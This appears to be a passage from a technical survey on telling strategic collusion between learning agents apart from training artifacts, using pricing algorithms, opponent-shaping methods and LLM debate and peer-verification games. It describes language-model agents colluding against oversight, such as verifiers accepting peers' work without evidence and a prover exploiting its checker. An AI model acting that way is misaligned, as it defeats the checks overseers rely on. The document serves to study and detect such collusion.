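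The result for random learners seems to conflict with the investment game, where programs that explored at a constant rate kept cooperating. The difference in update rules may explain this. A bandit's average weights all past payoffs equally, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's programs give recent payoffs more weight and add expected future ones. Either way, experimenters should report the whole update rule, because knowing only that the agents explored at random isn't enough to predict the outcome.

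### Learners that cannot collude

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) rules out collusion for a broad class of algorithms. An action $a$ is $\delta$-empirically dominated if a single other action would have earned more against the opponents' actual moves in all but a small share $\delta$ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that in the long run it plays $\delta$-empirically dominated actions in at most a share $\epsilon$ of rounds.

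The proof works by successive elimination. Some prices are dominated, meaning that another price is better whatever the rival charges, so both learners almost entirely stop using them. Other prices were good choices only against those dominated prices, so they then become dominated too. In the market that Nisan and Zerah analyse, this continues until the only remaining prices are within $2\epsilon$ of the competitive price, where neighbouring prices on the list are at most $\epsilon$ apart.

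The theorem for this market assumes two identical sellers, a finite list of prices whose range includes the competitive price, and a standard model of demand in which the cheaper seller gains customers gradually. It also requires both sellers to use domination-avoiding learners. The guarantee covers the long-run share of rounds, so it doesn't rule out an early collusive phase.

Many textbook algorithms qualify, including versions that remember a finite number of past prices, but matched deterministic bandits do not. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the high price is the worse choice in every round, yet these bandits keep charging it because they change prices together and never see what one would earn by undercutting the other. Low external regret is not enough either, because it means only that no single fixed action would have earned noticeably more on average. Nisan and Zerah construct a case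 in which two sellers with low external regret switch together between two very high prices.

Q-learners like those Calvano and colleagues studied fall outside the class for another reason: they give weight to future profits. Such a learner can pass up a profit now because a price war would cost it more later. A domination-avoiding learner can't do this, even with a memory of past prices.

Changing the learning algorithm can't always distinguish a training artifact from strategic collusion. Collusion sustained by threats, like accidental collusion, requires each seller to pass up an immediate gain. If an experimenter replaces far-sighted learners with ones that avoid dominated actions, both kinds will disappear. The disappearance is evidence of an artifact only if the new learner could have sustained a scheme of reward and punishment. To do that, it needs the same memory as the original learner,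 the same weight on future profits, and enough training to find the scheme.

### Smaller changes for language models

Replacing a language model's whole training algorithm is expensive and usually changes how well the model learns the task. Smaller changes can target particular ways that two learners' behavior may become coupled.

The simplest change is to rerun training with new random seeds. If the outcome depends on chance events early in training, the same setup will collapse in some runs and not in others, as it did in Zhou's runs with Gemma-3-12B. The experimenter should report the share of runs that collapse, since an average across runs would hide the split. A mixed result doesn't rule out strategic collusion, because some runs may fail to discover a strategy. Runs that start from the same pretrained model are also more alike than one might expect from their different seeds.

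Giving the two roles separate weights tests whether their behavior changes together because they are the same network. With shared weights, every update for one role also changes the other, and the two may give similar answers for the same reason that matched bandits charge the same price. If the pattern disappears after separation, sharing helped to produce it. But separation can also weaken strategic collusion, because a model may have been predicting its partner by working out what it would do itself, and that prediction becomes less accurate when the weights differ.

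Varying the learning rates tests whether the pattern depends on how fast the two roles learn relative to each other. Anil and colleagues found that extra verifier updates helped keep the verifier from ignoring the prover. It makes sense to try several ratios, with each role the faster learner in some runs, and to train until both roles have stopped improving. Otherwise, a slow learner may look honest only because it has not yet learned to exploit the reward.

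A further test is to freeze one model and train only the other, which shows whether both must learn for the pattern to form. If the pattern still forms, one learner can produce it alone. If it doesn't, the two had to adapt to each other, but the cause could be either drift or strategic collusion, because a frozen model can neither drift nor learn to reciprocate.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran a version of this test in the kind of coding game described earlier. One model was both proposer and solver, and a program supplied the correct solutions. They tracked the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities for each next token are. When entropy collapses, the model gives much the same answer every time and stops exploring alternatives. Entropy fell during self-play in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It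 stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter run where the proposer role received no updates.

Removing a stream of updates slowed the collapse, and Chae and colleagues suggest this is because updating both roles doubles the optimisation pressure on the model. A second experiment fits this explanation. They changed the proposer's reward so that it was highest for tasks the solver got right half the time. This had little effect on entropy, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

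This is suggestive, but freezing the proposer also reduces the total amount of training, so a run that updates both roles more gently would be a useful control. Falling entropy is only a warning sign here, because the solver's rewards still depended on correct solutions, so the check had not failed.

### Optimizers that anticipate the other player

So far, each learner has treated the other as part of its environment. Some training methods instead calculate how the other player will learn, so attributing apparent collusion to the optimizer is less informative.

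Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this idea against mode collapse. Ordinary training improves the generator against the current discriminator as though the discriminator would never change. The best reply to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image it rates as most real, so every update pushes the generator towards collapse. The unrolled method simulates $K$ learning steps of the discriminator and judges the generator by the result. If $f$ is the loss that the generator tries to reduce, and $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the two networks' weights, the new loss is

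$$f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\ \theta_D^K(\theta_G, \theta_D)\big).$$

Here $\theta_D^K$ stands for the discriminator's weights after the simulated steps. These weights depend on $\theta_G$, so the generator's gradient includes a term for how the discriminator would respond to changes in the generator. The generator's loss now penalizes a collapse before it happens, because the discriminator would soon learn to reject the repeated image.

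Metz and colleagues measured the effect with pictures of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 30.6 combinations without look-ahead, 65.4 with one step, 236.4 with five and 327.2 with ten. With a larger discriminator, one step lowered the average from 628.0 to 523.6, but ten steps raised it to 817.4. As a control on a simpler problem, they trained the generator against the discriminator's future version but left the reaction term out of the generator's gradient. The full method did better, so the benefit came from anticipating the discriminator's reaction and not just from training against a stronger discriminator.

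Training a model to anticipate its checker's response can weaken the check. In the prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues analysed, the prover learned to send only blanks because its gradient included the verifier's best reply.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea, LOLA, to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players score −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player scores −3. A player's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

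An ordinary learner adjusts its policy $\theta^1$ to raise its own expected return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ while treating the opponent's policy $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA learner considers its return after the opponent has taken one learning step of size $\eta$. With its own step size $\delta$, the update becomes

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

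The second term combines how much the opponent's policy affects the learner's return with how the learner's policy changes the direction of the opponent's next update. It rewards the learner for steering the opponent's learning in a direction that benefits the learner.

In 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged $-1.98$ a round, which is close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged $-1.06$, and most played tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. These LOLA learners could read the opponent's policy directly, so they differed from ordinary learners in their information as well as their update rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA learners that had to estimate the policy from observed moves, in a game where players cooperate by collecting mainly coins of their own colour. Those learners picked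 their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for learners with direct access. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

Swapping LOLA for an ordinary learner makes the cooperation disappear, so the optimizer is clearly part of the cause. But the swap also removes a model of the opponent, so it would be misleading to group this cooperation with the pricing accidents. The finished player is only five numbers. It answers defection with defection, as one would expect in strategic collusion, but it doesn't predict what its opponent will do. The opponent modelling happened during training and produced a policy that reciprocates.

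An experimenter therefore needs to check separately whether the training procedure computes the other agent's response and whether the trained agent does. For LOLA's tit-for-tat players, only the training procedure does. The reverse may be true of an LLM trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, because its update rule has no term for the partner but the model may be able to predict the partner's response from their conversation.

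The built-in model of the opponent can also be wrong. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the opponent is an ordinary learner, so two LOLA players each try to shape the other without accounting for being shaped in return. The experimenter can run a finer test than a complete swap of algorithms by varying the assumed step $\eta$, or the number of simulated steps $K$, and checking whether the outcome changes. Both methods become ordinary training when the varied setting is zero.

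Related methods now work on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that LLM agents can steer each other's learning in repeated games through interaction alone, without differentiating through the opponent's update. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, another opponent-shaping method. Across eight seeds, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. If two models in an oversight game treat each other this selectively, the experimenter should check the training code for an opponent-shaping method before concluding that the models developed the behavior on their own.

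## Changing the payoffs so that collusion cannot pay

An experimenter can also keep the learning algorithm and change the game. Strategic collusion often lasts because each agent expects to lose its partner's cooperation if it breaks the pattern. The experimenter can remove that reason by making retaliation impossible or too weak to matter. Collusion is then no longer an equilibrium, so this version of the game can serve as an impossibility control. If the agents still collude, something other than the threat of retaliation must be sustaining the pattern.

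### When a threat can sustain cooperation

In each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns $T$, where $T > R > P$. A payoff one round away is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose Bob cooperates until Alice defects, and then defects forever. If Alice always cooperates, her payoffs are worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. If she defects, she gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

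$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, the threshold is $2/4 = 0.5$. At $\delta = 0.5$, cooperation and defection are both worth 6. At $\delta = 0.3$, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the threat does not deter defection. The two sellers in the previous section earned 1 each at the high price, 0.625 at the low price and 1.25 by undercutting, so their threshold is 0.4. Bob cannot threaten anything worse than permanent defection, because Alice can always get at least $P$ by defecting herself. So below the threshold, no punishment can sustain constant cooperation.

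An experimenter can remove the threat by setting $\delta$ to zero. Alice then compares only the 3 she gets by cooperating with the 5 she gets by defecting, because later rounds don't count. Removing the players' memory works at any value of $\delta$. Bob can't react to a defection he doesn't remember, so Alice gains 2 by defecting and loses nothing later. A final round that both players know about also removes the threat. Neither can be punished after that round, so both defect in it. Defecting in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

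### Overcharging where collusion is impossible

Calvano and colleagues used zero memory and near-zero patience as controls for pricing algorithms. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 1 to make, and buyers pay up to 2. Each seller's program chooses from 15 prices and keeps an estimate of what each price earns. Without a threat, competition should push both sellers to the first price above cost, about 1.07. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared two ways of exploring.

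In the first, every estimate starts far too high. Any price the program tries earns less than estimated, so the program lowers that estimate and switches to another price, until its estimates match the profits it has earned. It never picks a price at random. In the second, the estimates start at neutral values, and the program picks prices entirely at random at first, then picks at random less and less often.

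Memoryless sellers with inflated estimates settled on prices well above cost, although the design made collusion impossible. Those that explored at random nearly always ended at a price of 1.07, and never more than one step above it. With 100 available prices instead of 15, their final prices were almost equal to cost.

The researchers then let the sellers remember the previous round's prices, which makes punishment possible if the sellers are patient enough. Sellers with inflated estimates still overcharged when $\delta$ was close to zero. Random explorers priced competitively at low $\delta$ and charged more as it rose, eventually earning over 80% of monopoly profits. This pattern matches the repeated-game condition, and Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices of patient random explorers can be genuinely collusive.

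More random exploration also brought prices closer to cost when the researchers mixed the two methods. They suggest that an early study of pricing algorithms found spurious collusion because its programs stopped exploring too quickly. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) offers evidence that too little exploration can produce outcomes that look collusive. An impossibility control therefore needs learners that explore enough to discover that undercutting is profitable.

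### The dispute over what the control shows

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, attribute high prices to the update rule instead. Their sellers have a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10, and they have no memory and ignore future profit. Programs that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged reached a median price of 8.34, while the highest competitive price was 2.13. Programs that also calculated what every other price would have earned reached 2.13 in all 100 simulations, after about 105 rounds.

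Random exploration helped Asker and colleagues much less than it helped Calvano and colleagues. Asker and colleagues added it for 10,000 rounds and then switched it off. The median final price fell from 8.03 with the least exploration to 4.15 with the most, still almost twice the competitive price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this work in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), pointing out that these programs still started with inflated estimates. The objection seems fair, but it also means an experimenter can't assume that adding some random exploration will remove training artifacts from a control.

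The two groups agree that high prices can't reflect genuine collusion when punishment is impossible, but they differ over how much punishment matters when it is possible. When Asker and colleagues gave their programs a memory of the last prices but still no weight on future profits, the median price was 8.75, compared with 10 at $\delta = 0.95$. They infer that much of the overcharging would occur without punishment. This is convincing for their learners, but it need not hold for random explorers, which priced competitively at low $\delta$.

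Their better-informed programs, which calculate the profit from every price, gave a result that looks more like a real threat. With no weight on the future they priced competitively, and with memory and $\delta = 0.95$ their median price rose to 6.25. But Asker and colleagues found that a program may avoid undercutting because of a price war that its rival would never start. The program can calculate this round's profit from a price it didn't charge, but it never experiences the rounds that would have followed, so its estimate of those rounds may be left over from the random starting values. Random exploration lowered the median to 4.59, which fits this explanation. So even when a pattern disappears with no weight on the future, the experimenter still has to check that the rival would actually punish undercutting.

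In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) more directly challenges the reading that the collusion is genuine. He reports that prices also stay high in a memoryless version of the market from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study. He argues that the programs form their estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and that the errors in those estimates persist after the experimenting stops. On his account, the apparent punishments come from the same learning process and don't cause the high prices.

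This seems to contradict the 2023 result, in which programs that had no memory and explored at random reached competitive prices, but the 2020 study used differentiated products and the 2023 control used identical ones. When products are identical, a small price cut wins every buyer, so a program may learn more easily that undercutting is profitable. Both results could therefore be right. The lesson for an experimenter is to change only the payoffs or the memory and keep the rest of the market the same.

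Timing can help explain a pattern that survives the control. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* varies the probability that two sellers update their prices at the same time. Memoryless sellers stopped colluding when simultaneous updates were rare, because they could no longer move to high prices together. Sellers that could see and react to each other's current price colluded across the range of probabilities. If a pattern among memoryless agents depends on simultaneous updates, it is very likely an optimization artifact.

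### Debaters who cannot both gain

Debate comes with an impossibility control already built in. Suppose the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total and their roles are symmetric. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection must then both give each debater half of the total, so $R = P$ and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{T-R}{T-R} = 1.$$

No debater that discounts the future at all can meet this condition. Bob can't deter Alice by threatening to return to ordinary competition, because she does just as well under it. If both debaters start making empty arguments under a purely constant-sum reward, the experimenter should look for a cause other than collusion.

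Actual rewards are often not purely constant-sum. The DeepMind debate experiments described earlier, for example, added penalties for length and formatting. A penalty can give the debaters something to gain together. Say that a long argument beats a short one 70% of the time, that equally long arguments win half the time each, and that writing a long argument costs 0.1. Alice's expected reward is then:

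| | Bob writes a short argument | Bob writes a long argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes a short argument | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Alice writes a long argument | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 0.5. Two debaters that can react to each other could keep their arguments short by threatening to write long ones, even if the judge needed the longer arguments to find the truth. A single debate with several turns might give them enough memory for this.

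The experimenter can test this by adding each debater's penalty to its opponent's reward. When both write long arguments, the penalties and additions cancel and each expects 0.5, the same as when both write short ones. Writing a long argument still gains Alice 0.1 whatever Bob does, and the change removes only the joint gain from brevity. That joint gain was part of the cause if the debaters now write longer arguments, and probably wasn't if nothing changes.

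If a format reward gives each debater a bonus for following a template, each can collect it whatever the other does. Both may end up filling in the template with little content, without needing to cooperate. Rerunning training without the bonus would show whether it caused the pattern.

Sharing weights between roles can change what a model learns from the payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains one language model to play both sides of zero-sum games. Training compares each reward with a baseline, roughly the average the model expects, and *SPIRAL* keeps a separate baseline for each role because one side may have an advantage. According to *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), using a single baseline for both roles biases the training updates, though strictly speaking a fixed baseline adds noise without pushing the model in a consistent direction. Either way, an experimenter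 should rule out an effect of the shared baseline before interpreting a pattern that appears only when the roles share weights.

A more serious fault can stop the model from learning to win at all. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs in its group. Suppose that training scores the same output in both roles of a zero-sum game and puts all the scores in one group. An output that earns $r$ in one role earns $-r$ in the other. Divided by the group's spread $\sigma$, these become two training signals that cancel exactly:

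$$\frac{r}{\sigma} + \frac{-r}{\sigma} = 0.$$

If the output also earns a format bonus $f$ in both roles, the two signals add up to $2(f - \bar f)/\sigma$, where $\bar f$ is the group's average bonus. This sum doesn't depend on who won, so the model would learn the format and nothing about the contest. Its two roles might then look as though they had agreed to stop competing. This doesn't happen if the roles have separate copies of the model, or if training scores each speech only in the role that produced it.

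### Why acceptance pays in the peer-verification game

In the peer-verification game, both agents receive the same reward, so they can easily gain together. The important question is whether either has to give something up for the other. Recall that without the log, accepting earns an expected $10p$ points and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the peer's work is correct. With the points for both verdicts added up, and with $p = 0.87$ as for the base model of Luo and colleagues, Alice can expect:

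| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| Alice rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

If acceptance counts as cooperation, then $R = 17.4$, $P = 2.6$ and $T = 10$. Here $T$ is smaller than $R$, so Alice loses by defecting even before Bob can respond. The formula for the threshold gives

$$\frac{10 - 17.4}{10 - 2.6} = -1,$$

and it gives $-1$ for any $p$ above one half. Even a player with no concern for the future has a discount factor above that. Mutual acceptance is individually profitable in every episode, so no model of the partner's strategy is needed to explain it.

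The agents may still have such a model, but the standard game can't show whether they depend on it, because an agent that thinks strategically and one that only learns from feedback both do best by accepting. An experimenter could tell these two kinds of agent apart with two other versions of the reward.

In one version, each agent earns points only for its own verdict. Alice still gains 7.4 points by accepting, but she no longer benefits when Bob accepts her work. If she had been accepting in the hope that he would accept hers in return, she should now accept less often. If she had been learning from her own feedback, she should accept about as often as before.

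In the other version, Alice earns 10 points when Bob accepts her work and loses 4 whenever she accepts his without the log. Mutual acceptance gives each agent 6, mutual rejection gives 0, and an agent that rejects while its peer accepts gets 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 0.4. Accepting Bob's work now makes sense for Alice only if it influences what he does later, so sustained mutual acceptance would be much better evidence of strategy. The agents shouldn't know which episode is the last, since knowing would remove the threat of later rejection. Luo and colleagues' experiments include neither version.

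Either change has to apply from the first episode. Stopping the reward after collusion has formed, as Cahyono did, tests whether the pattern persists, not whether it can form without the incentive.

### A penalty that grows with competence

A more obvious way to make collusion unprofitable is to punish agents for accepting wrong work. Luo and colleagues calculated how large the penalty would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong rejection cost 1. Accepting wrong work costs $1 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the added penalty. Without the log, the expected rewards are

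$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p.$$

Accepting pays better when $2p > (1-p)(2+\lambda)$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.87$ the right side is $1.48/0.13$, or about 11, so the extra penalty for a wrong acceptance would have to be about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict before rejection earned more reward. The required penalty rises as the agents get better at their tasks, to 36 times the reward at $p = 0.95$ and 196 times at $p = 0.99$.

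This makes a penalty awkward to use as a control. The experimenter has to measure $p$ for each model and type of task, and agents that learn only from feedback may never encounter the penalty. If errors are independent, an agent that accepts the work in all ten episodes has about a one-in-four chance ($0.87^{10}$) of seeing only correct work. In such a run the agent never incurs the penalty, so its continued acceptance is not evidence that it ignored the incentive.

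### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem with PROVE, a training method whose reward depends on whether the complete log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, peer's work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, peer's work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by one point for any value of $p$. With the log, a correct judgment earns more than refusing to check, so an agent can't get the highest reward by rejecting everything. A simple program compares the log with the peer's messages to decide whether the log arrived, so neither agent's opinion affects that decision.

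PROVE uses this reward only to update the model's weights. During the game, the agents still see the original points and read that their rejection of correct work was wrong. PROVE therefore trains agents to follow the rule while the incentive to break it remains, so it isn't an impossibility control. We also can't tell from its success what originally caused the unsupported acceptance, because a reward that makes such acceptance a loss should train away both a simple habit and a strategic one.

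Changing the reward isn't enough if training credits it to the wrong actions. Suppose the model does the same sequence of tasks four times. Three runs contain one unsupported acceptance each and score −1, while the fourth contains two and scores −2. The average is −1.25, so a method that gives each run a single score treats the first three as better than average. It then reinforces everything in them, including the unsupported acceptances. An experimenter could mistake the result for collusion that persists despite the new payoffs.

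PROVE instead compares each verdict with the same agent's verdict at the same point in the other runs. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts in that episode, and an agent's private reflection gets the reward of its next verdict. The steps an agent takes to solve its own task get a separate reward if its answer is correct.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The collusion rate fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 69 percentage points. Individual agents accepted without the log in 5.5% of verdicts, down from 72.5%, so the result doesn't depend on one agent in each pair refusing to do this while the other still does. Task success was 86.5%, compared with 87.0% before training.

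In tests six episodes long, run after four of the twelve training updates, the model trained with the full method solved 86.7% of its tasks and colluded in 8.3% of episodes. A version trained without the separate reward for solving tasks solved 80.8% and colluded in 25.0%. Training only the reviewing had made the model worse at the work, because the same weights do both.

When Luo and colleagues allowed messages long enough to carry the log, the trained model accepted in 92.3% of cases where the complete log had arrived, almost the same as before training. Acceptances without the complete log still made up 33.0% of all verdicts, down from 47.5%. In many of these, the log was nearly complete or had arrived in a format the checking program didn't recognise. Under a looser check that compared only letters and digits, the figure was 21.0%.

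## Forcing a deviation and training a fresh opponent

Changing the payoffs can show that a threat would be possible, but not that either agent would carry it out. To test that, an experimenter can make one agent break the pattern once and record how the other responds. The experimenter can also freeze one agent and train a new opponent against it from scratch. If the new opponent earns more than the original one did, the original pair was stuck in a pattern that was not an equilibrium.

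### A forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known forced deviation, in a pricing simulation. Two sellers offered similar but not identical products. Each seller's Q-learning program chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round, and learning continued until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Over 1,000 sessions, average profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

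The researchers then forced one program to undercut for a single round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round, before it returned to its learned strategy. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the undercutter's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

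This looks like a contingent strategy because the rival's response takes away the gain from cheating and then stops. A permanent price war would also deter cheating, but random experiments during learning would soon start one and trap both sellers in it. A temporary punishment avoids this. Calvano and colleagues also note that after small cuts, both prices fell further before they recovered. They argue that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not do this.

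### How a reflex can produce the same curve

Each program is a table with one reply for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. If most of these replies lead back to the usual prices through lower ones, any disturbance will cause a price war and then a recovery. Prices can overshoot on the way because neighbouring entries in the table need not be similar.

One control is to force a price rise, which benefits the rival. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow rises as well as cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same in 960 of 1,024 newly trained pairs, where the rival responded to a rise by cutting its price from about 1.78 to 1.51. In 914 pairs, all 225 starting points led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the return to high prices can't be a sign of forgiveness. Even pairs of random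 tables returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took 14 rounds instead of 5.

A punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the usual price, so the price-rise control isn't decisive. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore also matched each program with a scripted seller that cooperated until its opponent undercut it and then priced competitively forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut this seller within four rounds. A general ability to recognise a punisher therefore doesn't explain why the programs didn't undercut their own partners. Researchers still disagree, and *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the 2020 result as evidence of learned retaliation.

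The experimenter also needs to record which agent causes the loss. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained sellers that saw only their own past prices. When one seller was forced to cut its price, it then cut again and lost profit, while its rival, which couldn't see the cut, did not respond. An experimenter who looked only at the first seller's profits would have seen what looked like punishment by the rival.

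Punishment can also be real but too weak to deter deviation. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which used sellers trained by deep reinforcement learning, sellers still punished the deviation in about 20% of the runs where deviating was profitable.

### Language models in copied markets

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so an agent's behavior may change by chance after a forced deviation. To account for this, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced a deviation in one copy and used the same random seeds in both. Without a deviation, the copies agreed in 94–98% of calls to models that Tran and Yu ran themselves. They agreed in only 23–45% of calls to models accessed through OpenAI's API, so the estimates for those models are noisier.

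They also compared the response with that of a seller maximizing only its current-round profit. Such a seller lowers its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a rival's cut, only because its best price is now lower, so a response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that.

This comparison distinguished two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When each version played against a copy of itself, both earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when one copy of the first version was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other copy didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. The first version had learned not to undercut a rival that punished it, and it still didn't undercut when its opponent wouldn't punish it.

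The second version's copy matched the cut in full, so the cut lost money. That happened in only four of nine training runs, and in further tests cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. An experimenter should therefore try deviations of several sizes. Even full matching doesn't require opponent modelling, because the model only has to copy a price shown in its prompt. A model that is ready to punish a cut also won't necessarily collude. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full too, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

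### Regret and exploitability

Regret is the extra reward an agent would have earned from its best alternative action, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $x_i$ its action and $x_{-i}$ the actions of the others, its regret is

$$\delta_i = \max_{x'_i}\, r_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Exploitability holds the other agent's policy fixed instead of its actions, so the other agent can still react. It measures, as *ApproxED* (2023) puts it, how much players can gain by changing their strategy unilaterally. For Alice, with policy $\pi_A$ and expected total reward $V_A$ against Bob's policy $\pi_B$, this gain is

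$$\max_{\pi}\, V_A(\pi, \pi_B) - V_A(\pi_A, \pi_B).$$

If the gain is zero for both players, the pair is in a Nash equilibrium.

Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, give a cooperator 0 when the other player defects, and set the discount factor to 0.9. Alice and Bob have been cooperating, which is worth 30 to Alice if it continues. Her regret in any single round is 2, because defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3. What she could really gain depends on Bob's policy:

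| Bob's frozen policy | Alice defects once, then cooperates | Alice's best plan | Gain over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 32 | Always defect: 50 | 20 |
| Copies Alice's last move | 29.3 | Always cooperate: 30 | 0 |
| Defects for one round after she exploits him, then cooperates whatever she did | 29.3 | Always defect: 31.1 | 1.1 |

In the last row, a single forced defection loses Alice money, so Bob's threat seems to work. She can still gain by defecting in every round, because Bob forgives her even if she keeps defecting.

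### Training a newcomer, and how the search can fail

Courthoud froze one seller and retrained the other from the beginning of its exploration schedule. The retrained seller earned more if the frozen one had learned to charge high prices, but found nothing better if the frozen one always charged the competitive price. Courthoud proposes this gain as a sign of collusion. The gain does separate exploitable high prices from competitive ones, but it also means that any threats the frozen seller had were too weak to protect the high price, which points to a stuck pair.

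For small tables, researchers can calculate the best plan exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that it earned 17.5% more than the learned strategy on average, even though a one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs. The 2020 study had reported that about half of its sessions were in equilibrium and that sellers lost only 0.2% on average by not playing their best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation considered only single-step changes. Their own training used a fixed number of rounds, but five pairs trained to the original stopping rule still left a gain of 10.4%. That sample is small, so a larger replication under the original rule would be useful.

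Calculating the exact best response to a language model is impossible, so the experimenter has to train the newcomer. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used search and reinforcement learning to approximate the best response in large games, and its trained opponent learned to exploit an agent based on the game-playing program AlphaZero. If the newcomer's gain holds up in new games, the original pair was not in equilibrium, but finding no gain is much weaker evidence that it was.

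Tran and Yu describe a search that missed a profitable strategy. Against the rival that often undercut, an agent could have earned more by starting a costly price war early on. In each of nine training runs, the agent tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, and it never learned the strategy. When the researchers forced a price war into one in ten of the agent's responses, it learned the strategy in all four runs. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, found it in only one of 50 runs with the same amount of experience as the agent, but in 49 of 50 with 30 times as much.

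A weak search can thus make a stuck pair look like an equilibrium, and the experimenter may then attribute the pair's behavior to a threat that doesn't exist. To strengthen the search, the experimenter can put promising deviations into the newcomer's training data and start from several different models. The experimenter should also run the search against a partner with a known weakness, such as the overly forgiving Bob in the table. If the search can't find a profitable deviation against that partner, its failure to find one against the real partner is only weak evidence that none exists.

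### Regret in teams of language models

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to audit groups of cooperating LLM agents. The agents divide up tasks such as software tickets, patient transfers or meetings, and a formula gives the team's total score and each agent's share of it. An auditor can therefore calculate what a different choice would have scored, without having to rerun the conversation.

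The audit uses two main measures. Overall regret is the score the whole team loses compared with the best possible assignment. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If the two suspected colluders have regrets of 1 and 3 and the other two agents have regrets of 4 and 6, the coalition advantage is $5 - 2 = 3$.

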